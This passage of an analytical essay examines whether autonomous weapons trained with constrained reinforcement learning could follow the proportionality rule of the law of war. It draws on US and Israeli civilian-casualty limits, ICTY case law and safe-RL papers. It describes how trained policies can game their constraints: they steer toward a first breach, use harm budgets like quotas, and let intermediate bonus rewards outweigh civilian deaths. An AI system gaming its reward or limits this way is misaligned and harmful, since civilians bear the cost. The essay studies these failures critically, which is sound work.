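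The legal proportionality rule already uses expected harm, so uncertainty about how many civilians will die does not by itself create Jackson and Smith's problem. The problem does arise for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in the weapon's sights is a civilian. Engineers can limit the probability of such errors with chance constraints, but an armed force that carries out 1,000 strikes at a 1% risk should still expect about ten to be wrong. It can defend that risk only if it does not know in advance which strikes those will be. An average limit lets the weapon strike even when its estimate already shows that the strike would be wrong.

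## Military advantage changes with circumstances, while a harm budget is fixed

A weapon can avoid disproportionate strikes only if its design accounts for both civilian harm and military advantage. A harm budget limits only the harm. Advantage depends on how the fighting is going, so it can vanish within hours even if the target and the people around it stay the same.

### One bridge at four moments

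Suppose an enemy armoured brigade is driving towards a river and will reach the only bridge at noon. People from a nearby town walk across the bridge all day, so attacking it at any hour would kill six of them on average. The table shows the military advantage of attacking at four moments, in the same arbitrary points as before.

| Moment | Effect of destroying the bridge | Advantage | Expected deaths |
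|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Stops the brigade | 30 | 6 |
| 4 p.m., after the brigade has crossed | Delays a few stragglers | 1 | 6 |
| Two days later, as the brigade retreats | Traps the brigade | 25 | 6 |
| A week later, as the attacker prepares to advance | Blocks the attacker's own troops | None | 6 |

A lawyer might accept six deaths in the morning and again during the retreat, but probably not to delay a few stragglers. A week later, the bridge would not even be a lawful target, because Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I requires that destroying an object offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

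No limit on harm alone can distinguish these four attacks. A cap of six or more deaths per attack allows all four, and a lower cap forbids all four. An average limit can't distinguish them either, because each attack counts as six deaths against the budget.

### The American cut-off value

The law gives no number for "excessive" harm, which JURIST describes as an ambiguity that attackers can easily exploit. Some armed forces have set their own numbers. The US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the officer in charge needed approval from someone more senior.

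Defense Daily traced the history of these values in 2021, relying largely on Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar. According to Gersten, a military lawyer in Florida forbade the strike because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were bodyguards rather than civilians. Omar drove away and the Americans lost track of the car. Some months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A commander with a limit of six who counted four civilians could then strike, and the lawyers would have no reason to object.

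The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later values depended on the target. Gersten gave 30 as the figure for Osama bin Laden and said it was typically zero for a low-level commander. These values partly reflected military advantage, but only by category of target. A value for "bridges" would stay the same throughout the day, even if the advantage of destroying a particular bridge changed.

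The cut-off value determined who decided on a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. If it were five, both attacks on the bridge would go to a senior officer, who could approve the morning attack and refuse the afternoon one. If it were ten, the local commander could decide on both but would still have to apply the proportionality rule to each.

During the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to risk 14 or 15 civilian deaths. Gersten recalled that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and left the proportionality judgement to him. One officer's recollection is limited evidence, but it suggests that the senior review rarely stopped a strike. The cut-off may still have prevented some, because officers may have held back strikes they did not expect Austin to approve.

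The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a military adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, also thought they served little purpose, because the military did not check its predictions of civilian deaths against what happened. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that without a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much harm is acceptable.

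Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. That effect is hard to isolate because the United States relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city would probably have killed more civilians under any rules. David Deptula, a retired air force general, objected that the value of zero in force for much of the Obama administration was far stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Both could be right, since a very low limit might save civilians from some strikes while preventing others that were lawful and useful.

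An autonomous weapon without a radio link could not refer a doubtful strike to anyone, so it would lose the most useful part of this system. Its designers would have to make the cut-off a fixed instruction. The weapon would let the brigade cross the bridge if the cut-off were five, and would still destroy the bridge after the brigade had gone if it were ten.

### Reported Israeli limits per strike and per day

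*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation into the war in Gaza. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but only rarely ten or more.

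Israeli protocols had four risk levels, allowing zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard. Senior commanders approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. The figure of 20 therefore resembled the American cut-off in that it marked how much harm mid-ranking officers could approve by themselves. Officers still had to conclude that each strike was proportionate.

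At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, a further order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. The high command dropped this limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

The Times reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* and The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* all attributed the findings to the Times, so they do not independently confirm the numbers. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It called the conflict "unprecedented", citing the scale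 of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels under Gaza.

A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. A defender of the order could add that military advantage really had increased that day, because stopping a Hamas fighter matters more when gunmen are inside Israeli towns. But that argument works best for fighters who were taking part in the attack or about to join it. The new limit covered thousands of targets at once, including small ammunition stores and people suspected of handling Hamas's money. The advantage of attacking each of them can hardly have risen by the same amount at the same time.

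The daily limit was closer to a harm budget, because it pooled many attacks. It allowed 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians, or 100 that each endangered five. Suppose the day's strikes had already endangered 496 civilians when officers found a rocket crew about to fire, with six civilians nearby. The limit would block that strike, although that morning it had allowed officers to endanger 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking fighter.

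Israeli officials described the daily limit as a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point whom the Times consulted, warned that mid-ranking officers might treat it as a quota they had to reach. Kingsley's account doesn't show that they did. A training program, however, would use a harm budget much as Schmitt feared, because the best policy uses the entire budget whenever more harm brings more reward.

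In November 2023, the military halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking fighter who posed no imminent threat. The change connected the limit to military advantage, since a fighter's rank and the threat he poses affect what an attack can achieve. But the military still applied one number to a large class of attacks.

### How far experts disagree

If a fixed limit does not account for military advantage, the obvious alternative is to ask experts to judge each attack. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliable such judgements are. Its two-scenario experiment, mentioned earlier, surveyed 960 members of the American public as well as the academics and officers.

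The researchers checked whether the experts agreed with each other, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded appropriately to relevant facts, while the public did worse. But neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement with their peers. Agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, according to CFHU.

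Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing piece as a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. If proportionality worked by simple multiplication, the rule would be

permitted deaths = *k* × advantage,

and the experts would agree that *k* is positive but not on its size. Suppose one expert uses *k* = 0.1 and another uses *k* = 0.5. For the attack on the bridge at ten in the morning, worth 30 points, the first would permit three deaths and the second 15, so they would disagree about an attack with six expected deaths. At four in the afternoon, when the attack is worth one point, neither would permit even one death.

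Experts whose coefficients differ by a factor of five can therefore agree about many attacks. Unlike the experts, a fixed harm limit gives everyone the same answer, but it does not respond to military advantage, the part of the principle that the experts handled well.

In *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), three of the researchers revisited the results and concluded that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. They suggested approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concluded instead that the law should concentrate on the procedures an armed force follows before deciding to attack and on how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Either approach might improve human decisions, but neither produces the answer that a training program needs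 for each situation.

### Programs that learn an expert's rule

One way to get those answers is to take them from a single source. Maathuis (2026), in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained a program to classify attacks as proportional or disproportional. It described each attack by four features:

- civilian injury, rated low, medium or high;
- civilian deaths, rated low, medium or high;
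- damage to civilian objects, yes or no;
- military advantage, rated low, medium or high.

These features give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible situations. At each training step, the program received a random situation and chose an answer. It gained ten points if its answer matched an expert rule and lost ten if it did not. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-term reward for each answer in each situation and corrects the relevant estimate after every attempt.

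The program reached 100% accuracy, labelling 34 situations proportional and 20 disproportional, as the rule did. Those numbers add up to 54, so the program was tested on the same situations it was trained on. With so few situations and only two possible answers, it could try both answers in every situation during training and remember which one earned points. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it could label new situations correctly.

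The score shows that the program reproduced the rule. It would have been just as high if the expert had labelled all 54 situations proportional, or had reversed every label. Maathuis also trained a version that counted psychological harm as injury. The rule then labelled 22 situations disproportional instead of 20, and the program again scored 100%. Whether to count psychological harm is a legal question, and the program was equally accurate whichever way the designer answered it.

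A second study, Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, compared two other training methods on the same 54 situations. PPO, which adjusts the probability of each answer in small steps, again scored 100%. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, scored about 44% without psychological harm and 41% with it. If the expert rule was the same as in the Q-learning study, a program that always answered "proportional" would have scored 63% and 59%, respectively.

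An armed force that watched only SARSA's reward during training would have had no warning that the program was wrong more often than right. Without psychological harm, its total reward levelled off at about 48 points per training run, close to the 52 points that PPO earned with perfect answers. Maathuis attributed SARSA's errors to biased estimates and too little exploration. But at SARSA's test accuracy of 44%, the expected reward for each answer is 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a large positive total.

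The programs clearly improve on a harm budget in one respect, because they take military advantage as an input and could therefore treat the bridge differently before and after the brigade crossed. But someone would first have to rate the advantage as high in the morning and low in the afternoon, and that rating is a large part of the legal judgement. The categories are also coarse. If "high" harm began at ten deaths, for instance, the programs could not distinguish ten deaths from 400.

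Maathuis acknowledged that PPO's perfect score might reflect overfitting, in which a program learns its examples too closely to handle new ones, and called for more variables and other data. A test on unseen situations would be better evidence of learning. But if one expert still supplied the correct answers, the test would measure how well the program predicts that expert. Given the disagreement that De Wijze and colleagues found, another equally qualified expert could have written a different rule.

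### When the mission reward stands in for advantage

A weapon trained under an average harm limit learns from a reward and a harm budget, not from an expert's verdicts, so any information about military advantage has to come through the reward. The budget determines the shadow price, which is the least reward per expected death for which the weapon will attack.

Suppose the designers think the weapon is equally likely to find the bridge before or after the brigade has crossed. They might give the bridge its average value, (30 + 1)/2 = 15.5 points. If each death counts as two points, the weapon would compare 15.5 with 12 and attack at both times. With the true values, it would attack in the morning, when the bridge is worth 30 points, and hold back in the afternoon, when it is worth 1. Tightening the budget would not solve the problem. If that raised the weight of each death to three points,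 the weapon would compare 15.5 with 18 and never attack, even in the morning.

This is a second kind of averaging, and it can cause excessive attacks even when the weapon predicts civilian deaths perfectly. The reward may also be correct on average across all missions but badly wrong in each one.

A better reward would depend on whether the brigade had crossed. Training could then produce the right behaviour at both times, if the weapon had this information in the field. Its camera might show the same bridge both times, because the difference could be the position of a brigade 30 kilometres away or an order to advance that exists only at the attacker's headquarters. Military advantage depends partly on the attacker's own plans, so better sensors alone could not detect it.

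Rewards also tend to include points unrelated to military advantage. A program learns slowly if it earns nothing until a mission succeeds, so designers often add small rewards for steps along the way. Suppose a weapon earns four points for releasing a missile within range of a target, whether or not the missile does any damage. If the penalty is two points per expected civilian death, that bonus outweighs one such death. The designers meant the bonus to help the program learn, but the training program adds it to the reward for destroying the target and weighs the total against civilian deaths. Points for finishing early or saving fuel can have the same effect.

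### Human thresholds and new law

In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) defended autonomous weapons against Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. They proposed that people set conservative limits on the civilian harm a weapon may cause and adjust them as circumstances change. A human would weigh harm against advantage, and the weapon would only have to compare its estimate of harm with the current limit.

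For the bridge, a commander could set the limit at six deaths in the morning and lower it to zero once the brigade had crossed. The limit would be right at both times, and the weapon would not have to assess the battle. The commander would also avoid the mistake of using an average value by judging the advantage as it stood that day.

The method depends on the update arriving. If the brigade finished crossing at two o'clock and jamming delayed the commander's message until three, the weapon could destroy the bridge before then under a limit that was no longer justified. Designers could reduce this danger by making each limit expire after a short time, so that a weapon that lost contact would return to a limit of zero. It would then pass up some lawful attacks, but it would not act on an old assessment of advantage.

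An adjustable limit also depends on the judgment of the people who adjust it. The Israeli order of 7 October was a human response to new circumstances, and it raised the limit for a vast range of targets. Schmitt's later warning about quotas also applies. If a weapon may cause up to six deaths, nothing in its training favors an attack that causes two over one that causes six, unless its designers also penalize harm below the limit.

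In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, Martin (2025) doubts that autonomous weapons could apply the proportionality rule reliably and predictably in every setting, because the rule requires complex judgement that depends on context. States have been unable to agree on restrictions in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Martin considers a ban unlikely. Martin therefore argues for adjusting humanitarian law to regulate how armed forces use these weapons.

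A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, is more confident and argues that armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully. But the contributor would generally rule out long unsupervised missions, unfamiliar surroundings and any other situation in which the weapon might respond unpredictably. Martin has a similar concern about certain operational settings, and both treat the main question as how to regulate the weapons.

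Additional Protocol I does not specify how long a commander may rely on an assessment of military advantage after activating a weapon. States could fill this gap with new law that requires a person to renew the assessment at fixed intervals and the weapon to stop attacking if nobody does. The right interval would depend on the target. An hour might be short enough for a fortified headquarters that has not moved in months, but far too long for a bridge that a brigade can cross in 40 minutes.

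## Expected harm, actual harm and the information behind the estimate

Additional Protocol I and a CMDP both refer to expected harm, but the two expectations depend on different information. The treaty forbids attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, while a CMDP limits the expected cost of a mission. Since an expectation in mathematics is an average, a defender of average limits could cite the treaty's wording to argue that the two rules measure the same thing.

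### Mission average, expected harm and actual harm

Suppose an armed force uses autonomous weapons to destroy rocket trucks. In 98% of missions, the weapon finds a truck on an open road, where a strike kills 0.1 civilians on average. In the other 2%, the truck stands beside a covered market that opens every second day. A strike there kills 80 people when the market is open and nobody when it is closed. The weapon's camera shows the roof but not whether anyone is underneath, and the weapon strikes wherever it finds a truck.

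The mission average is the average number of deaths per mission. The expected harm of an attack is the average number of deaths over the outcomes that are still possible, given the information available when the attacker decides. The actual harm is the number of people the attack kills.

A basic result in probability, the law of total expectation, connects the mission average with the expected harm of each attack. If H is the number of deaths and I is the information available at the time, then

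E[H] = P(I = i₁) × E[H | I = i₁] + P(I = i₂) × E[H | I = i₂] + …

where E[H | I = i] is the expected number of deaths given the information i. Here I is the truck's location. Beside the market, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, so

E[H] = 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 40 = 0.898.

The weapon meets a budget of one death per mission on average, although every strike beside the market has 40 expected deaths. Each of those strikes actually kills either 80 people or none.

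Whether a strike is proportionate depends on its expected harm, as the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made clear in the trial of Stanislav Galić. According to the tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the rule refers to "expected" damage and "anticipated" advantage, not to the damage an attack causes or the advantage it achieves. The judges also cited a declaration in which Germany rejected judging decisions about attacks with hindsight.

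An attack can therefore kill many civilians and still be lawful, for example if a family was hiding in a remote ammunition store and no reasonable inquiry would have revealed them. Conversely, if 40 expected deaths are excessive for one truck, an attacker who strikes without knowing whether the market is open breaks the rule, even if the market is closed and nobody dies. Sari makes a similar point about indiscriminate attacks in *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (Lieber Institute, 2025). A missile fired blindly into a suburb is unlawful even if it hits no one, because the rules concern how attackers direct their attacks.

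Luck can still affect criminal liability. Under the ICTY's judgment in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the crime of attacking civilians requires death or serious injury, so a strike on a market that happened to be empty would not be that crime.

Actual harm is also evidence of what the attacker should have expected, but judges have sometimes seemed to require findings about it. In the *Gotovina* case, as Gillard recounts, the attackers fired 12 shells from about 25 kilometres away at an apartment in a mainly civilian district where Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, was thought to be. The trial judges found the risk to civilians excessive. The appeals judges objected, among other things, that the trial judges had made no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. Such findings could help show how dangerous the shelling was, but if the rule concerns expected harm, a breach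 cannot depend on them.

### The reasonably well-informed attacker

The ICTY judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. They chose this standard because a rule based only on what the attacker actually expected would let careless officers comply by never thinking about civilians. The standard takes into account that an officer may have only a map and two minutes to decide, but it does not excuse leaving an intelligence report unread.

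For a criminal conviction, the prosecution must also prove that the accused launched the attack wilfully, knowing the circumstances that created the expectation of excessive casualties. An officer who carelessly overlooks a crowd could break the proportionality rule without committing the crime.

Later documents often refer to a reasonable commander instead of a reasonable person. Gisel notes that one critic found this unsatisfactory unless the commander is defined "in more civilian terms". The choice could matter if soldiers tolerate more civilian harm than other people do.

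Gillard treats the information reasonably available to an attacker as a minimum, so an attacker who has more must use it. Experience also changes what is foreseeable. One expert in Gisel's report said that the effects of power cuts in the 1990–1991 Gulf War were not fully foreseeable at the time, but that attackers in later wars could no longer call them hypothetical. In 2003 the American-led coalition attacked switching stations, which are easier to repair than power stations.

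Estimates of military advantage also depend on what the attackers know. In the Galić case, shells hit a crowd of about 200 at a football tournament, including many children, and half of the victims were soldiers. The judges weighed the expected harm against the military advantage, but Gillard notes that they found no clear sign that the attackers knew soldiers were there. Attackers who did not know this had no military objective in mind, so Gillard considers the shelling indiscriminate, with no military advantage to weigh against the harm.

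### A 1% chance of 500 deaths

Lawyers disagree about how likely harm must be before an attacker "expects" it. The states that negotiated the Protocol chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of". In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write that the chosen phrase appears to require more certainty, although the official who reported on the negotiations could not explain how the two phrases differed in substance.

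Two hypothetical attacks offer the same military advantage. One has a 1% chance of killing 500 people, perhaps because the blast might rupture a chemical tank, and otherwise kills nobody. The other is certain to kill five.

Schmitt and Schauss propose a probability-weighted sum. For each civilian or civilian object at risk, they multiply its value by the probability of harm, and then add up the results:

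expected harm = Σ (value × probability of harm).

Under the formula, expected harm is the value of the harm multiplied by its probability. If every life has the same value, an attack with a 1% chance of killing 500 people has an expected harm of five deaths, the same as an attack certain to kill five. Military advantage is discounted in the same way, by multiplying the value of the desired effect by the probability of achieving it. The attack is unlawful if the expected harm is excessive in relation to the discounted advantage. The formula is presented as a way of thinking about the decision, not as a calculation for officers to carry out.

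Gillard agrees that "expected" implies no particular degree of certainty and that less likely harm should get less weight. In *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* (2019), Van den Boogaard treats an attack's probability of success as a third component of the rule.

Schmitt and Schauss contrast their approach with two others. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines "expected" as more likely than not. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which covers cyber operations, most of the experts held that attackers must count harm in full once they reasonably expect it and ignore it if it is merely speculative. A minority preferred to discount harm by its probability.

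| Meaning of "expected" | Deaths counted for a 1% chance of 500 | Deaths counted for a certain five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted sum | 5 | 5 |
| More likely than not | 0 | 5 |
| Counted in full unless speculative | 500, or 0 if a 1% chance is speculative | 5 |

The more-likely-than-not reading has strange results. A 49% chance of 500 deaths, which averages 245 deaths, would not count against an attack, even if the attack could destroy only one abandoned truck.

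The answer can depend on how the attacker describes the harm. Suppose 500 people are scattered around a target, and each has an independent 1% chance of dying. An attacker who considers them one by one would count no deaths, because no one person is likely to die. But the chance that at least one dies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the most likely total is five.

Counting all 500 deaths when their probability is only 1% could rule out many attacks near towns. Schmitt and Schauss argue that this would unduly restrict military action, but that ignoring the danger altogether would disregard a real risk to civilians. They add that the methods armed forces use to estimate civilian harm already account for factors that affect its probability, such as distance from the blast and the strength of buildings.

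The weighted sum is the most convincing of these readings, but it treats a small risk of disaster like a smaller, certain loss. For example, a 1% chance of killing 500 people counts the same as killing five for certain. A thousand attacks of either kind would cause 5,000 deaths on average, but the risky attacks would cause them in about ten disasters. Anyone who thinks it worse to kill 500 people at once than to kill five on each of 100 occasions would have to give large disasters extra weight.

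Schmitt and Schauss also exclude purely speculative harm, but they do not set a probability below which harm counts as speculative. A better test would be whether evidence supports the estimate. A 1% risk that a tank will rupture is not speculative if tests show one rupture in every 100 blasts, whereas a guessed 10% risk may be.

Designers who average simulated deaths adopt the weighted sum, whether or not they have considered the legal debate. Each attack would then count as five deaths against the budget. But simulations can easily miss the rare disaster. In 100 simulated runs of the risky attack, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies in any of them, which would make the recorded average zero.

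### Doubt about facts and doubt about excessiveness

The weighted sum also conflicts with the law's treatment of people whose status is uncertain. If an attack would certainly kill ten people, each equally likely to be a civilian or a combatant, the formula gives five expected civilian deaths. But Article 50 of the Protocol requires the attacker to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, so all ten should count. The attacker can discount harm when it is unclear whether the blast will reach someone, but not because it is unclear whether that person is a civilian.

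In *Proportionality and Doubt*, a reply to Gillard in Just Security, Haque uses a similar case to ask what a commander should do when unsure whether an attack is proportionate. An attack on a military building will almost certainly kill people nearby. In one version, the attackers suspect that these people are combatants but have serious doubts, and the deaths would be excessive if they were civilians. In the other, the attackers know the people are civilians but cannot tell whether the deaths would be excessive.

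The presumption of civilian status forbids the attack if the people may be combatants. Haque argues that the attackers must also hold back when they know the people are civilians, because the risk of causing excessive harm is the same. It would be illogical to forbid an attack that may kill no civilians but permit one that is certain to kill some. Haque also warns that commanders may undervalue civilians, particularly those who support the enemy, and overvalue their own military advantage.

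Gillard is more permissive, accepting that attackers have a fairly broad margin of judgement if they collect the required information and act reasonably and in good faith. Haque objects that a margin of judgement gives a commander no guidance on how to use it. Haque's own rule does not specify how many deaths to count for a 1% chance of 500 deaths, but it would require a commander to refrain from attacking if they have serious doubts about whether that risk is excessive.

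### The commander's information and the weapon's information

An estimate also depends on who makes it. In the market example, suppose the commander has a calendar of market days but does not know where the weapon will find a truck. The weapon's sensors show where the truck is, but its software has no calendar.

| Information used | Expected deaths on a market day | Expected deaths when the market is closed |
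|---|---|---|
| Calendar only (commander at activation) | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Location only (weapon at the strike) | 40 | 40 |
| Calendar and location | 80 | 0 |

Every figure in the table is correct given the information used to calculate it. On a market day, a strike beside the market would kill 80 people. Neither the commander's estimate nor the weapon's shows this, although the armed force has all the information needed to work it out.

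The standard from the Galić judgment refers to a person, which suggests that the commander's estimate is the relevant one. But if the commander's average of 1.7 deaths were the only test, a weapon could lawfully strike a truck even after its camera had shown a crowd around it. The ICRC's view that every foreseeable strike must be lawful avoids this result, because a commander who knows that the market is open and that a truck may be beside it can foresee a strike with 80 expected deaths.

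It is harder to say how the law should treat facts that only the weapon's sensors have recorded. Under Gillard's rule, an attacker must use any extra information it actually possesses, which could include these facts because the weapon belongs to the attacker. But if the weapon has no radio link, no human can use that information before the strike. The designers would have to make the weapon respond to it, for example by holding fire when its camera shows a crowd.

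The armed force could also load the calendar into the weapon before activation. The average estimate beside the market would stay the same, since 80 and zero still average 40. But the weapon could then hold fire on market days and still destroy trucks when the market is closed. Without the calendar, it would have to hold fire whether or not the market was open to comply with the rule.

### Biased estimates

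These estimates help only if the weapon calculates them correctly. Suppose its software predicts 0.898 deaths for every strike. That prediction is exactly right on average, so comparing total predicted deaths with total actual deaths would reveal no error. But the software would also predict 0.898 deaths for a strike beside the market, where the correct figure is 40. Testers therefore need to compare predictions with results separately for each kind of situation.

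Even if errors in a weapon's harm estimates average out to zero, the strikes it carries out can be more harmful than estimated when it uses those estimates to decide whether to strike. Suppose a certain kind of attack has 10 expected deaths, and the software is equally likely to estimate 5 or 15. If the weapon strikes only when the estimate is 8 or lower, it will strike only when the estimate is 5, so the expected deaths from every strike will be twice the estimate.

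Software can also leave out harm that is difficult to model, such as deaths at a hospital that loses its power supply. In an example from Gisel's report, the hospital's generators have fuel for a week, and nobody knows whether more will arrive. The report warns that attackers may not ignore expected harm that they cannot measure precisely, however precise their methods for estimating civilian harm appear.

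A reasonable attacker would correct for such errors once they became apparent. Before an armed force has evidence of a bias, a commander might reasonably rely on software that passed careful tests, and a strike that killed more people than predicted might still be lawful. But once the force learns from its records that strikes estimated to kill five people kill ten on average, a commander should treat an estimate of five as ten. If the commander could justify at most eight deaths, the weapon would have to stop making those strikes, even though its software still put them within the limit.

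## Chance constraints, tail-risk limits and almost-sure limits

Even a weapon that estimates harm perfectly can carry out excessive attacks if its only limit is on average harm. Designers can choose a stricter limit instead. Some limits restrict the probability of serious harm or the average harm over the worst missions, while others cap the harm in every mission or at every step.

### Seven formulations and their relations

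In their survey, Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways to write a safety limit. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t of a mission, P is probability, and ε is a tolerance such as 1%. "Almost surely" means with probability one.

| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ *d* |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | E[number of steps in an unsafe state] ≤ *d* |
| Mission-wide chance constraint | P(any step is in an unsafe state) ≤ ε |
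| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ *d*ₜ for every t |
| Almost-sure limit on the total | P(c₀ + c₁ + … ≤ *d*) = 1 |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, same cap throughout | P(cₜ ≤ *d*) = 1 for every t |
| Almost-sure limit at each step, cap may vary | P(cₜ ≤ *d*ₜ) = 1 for every t |

The limit on expected cost at each step averages over missions, so it does not constrain each attack, though it may look as if it does. A strike that kills ten people at the fifth step of one mission can comply if the weapon does not fire at the fifth step of enough others.

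Wachi and colleagues prove that some of these limits can be rewritten as others. Limiting the number of unsafe steps is the same as limiting total cost if each unsafe step costs one unit and every other step costs nothing. An almost-sure limit on the total is equivalent to an almost-sure limit at each step, where the cap is what remains of the mission's budget. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the amount left. They similarly rewrite the limit on expected total cost as a limit on expected cost at each step, where the cap is the average remaining budget.

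They conclude that the two per-step limits with varying caps are the most general. But the caps in the rewritten versions depend on what the policy has already done, so a limit that formally applies to each step can still allow more harm at a later step because the policy showed restraint earlier.

The mission-wide chance constraint is harder to express as a limit on an average. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 1%. But this limit can be much too strict. If a system that enters an unsafe state usually stays there for ten steps, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps allows only about a 0.1% chance of entering one.

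### Chance constraints on a step and on a mission

A policy can have a small expected cost and still a significant chance of an unsafe mission, as *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) points out. A chance constraint limits that probability directly. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish two kinds:

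one step: P(next state is unsafe, given the current state) ≤ ε

whole mission: P(any state in the mission is unsafe) ≤ ε

The one-step version is closer to the proportionality rule because it applies to each decision in the situation the weapon has found. Suppose a strike counts as unsafe if it kills more than five civilians, and the tolerance is 1%. If a weapon makes 200 independent strikes, each with exactly that risk, the chance of at least one breach is

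1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

and the expected number of breaches is two. This is the problem that Jackson and Smith raised with their two skiers, on a larger scale.

A lawful attack can kill more people than anyone expected, so an 87% chance of a breach does not mean that the weapon will probably break the law. The more serious problem is that the constraint limits the chance of a breach but not its size. A strike with a 1% chance of killing six people complies, and so does one with a 1% chance of killing 600, although the expected deaths are 0.06 and 6. A strike certain to kill five people also complies, even if it destroys only an empty truck.

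A further defect of a mission-wide constraint is that it stops limiting harm after the first breach. To train for such a constraint, Cordiano and colleagues add a record of whether a breach has occurred to the state and count only the first breach. The expected count equals the probability of a breach, so the chance constraint becomes an average limit of ε. The usual Lagrangian method then applies, with the multiplier as the penalty for a first breach. Later breaches on the same mission carry no penalty, and Cordiano and colleagues note that the best policy after the first one maximizes performance without regard to safety. If a weapon killed six people with its first strike, the constraint would add no penalty for any further deaths on that mission.

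The policy may even steer toward the first breach. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that do this because unsafe runs have a lower task cost. In its simplest test environment, unsafe runs under the standard method had an average task cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for safe runs. The paper proposes optimizing only the performance of safe runs, which raised the average cost of unsafe runs to 6.85 and left that of safe runs almost unchanged, at 16.23. The averages over all runs imply that the share of unsafe runs fell from about 42% to 39%, so the change removed the advantage of breaking the constraint without making breaches much rarer.

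Cordiano and colleagues extend mission-wide constraints to systems that run indefinitely, without assuming that breaches stop after some known time. They also prove that if the risk of successive policies approaches a fixed value, their method settles on a single policy that meets the constraint without random choices. That condition can fail, as it did for the delivery robot in the earlier example, which kept switching between two driving styles. In their test case, a vehicle moving in two dimensions must reach a target with at most a 10% chance of hitting a rectangular obstacle, which is also far simpler than a weapon's task.

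### Limits on the worst outcomes

Limits on tail risk take the size of a breach into account. The most common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines as the average of the worst share ε of outcomes. If C is the total cost of a mission, the limit is CVaR(C) ≤ *d*, where

CVaR(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε.

The best choice of η is the cost at which the worst share begins. Suppose that of 100 missions, 95 kill nobody, four kill five people each and one kills 40. The average is 0.6 deaths per mission. The worst 5% of missions kill a total of 60 people, so CVaR at 5% is 12 deaths per mission. A chance constraint that allowed deaths on up to 5% of missions would accept this record, and would still accept it if the worst mission had killed 4,000.

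A CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same cap and tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, if more than 1% of missions exceeded the cap, every mission in the worst 1% would exceed it, and so would their average harm.

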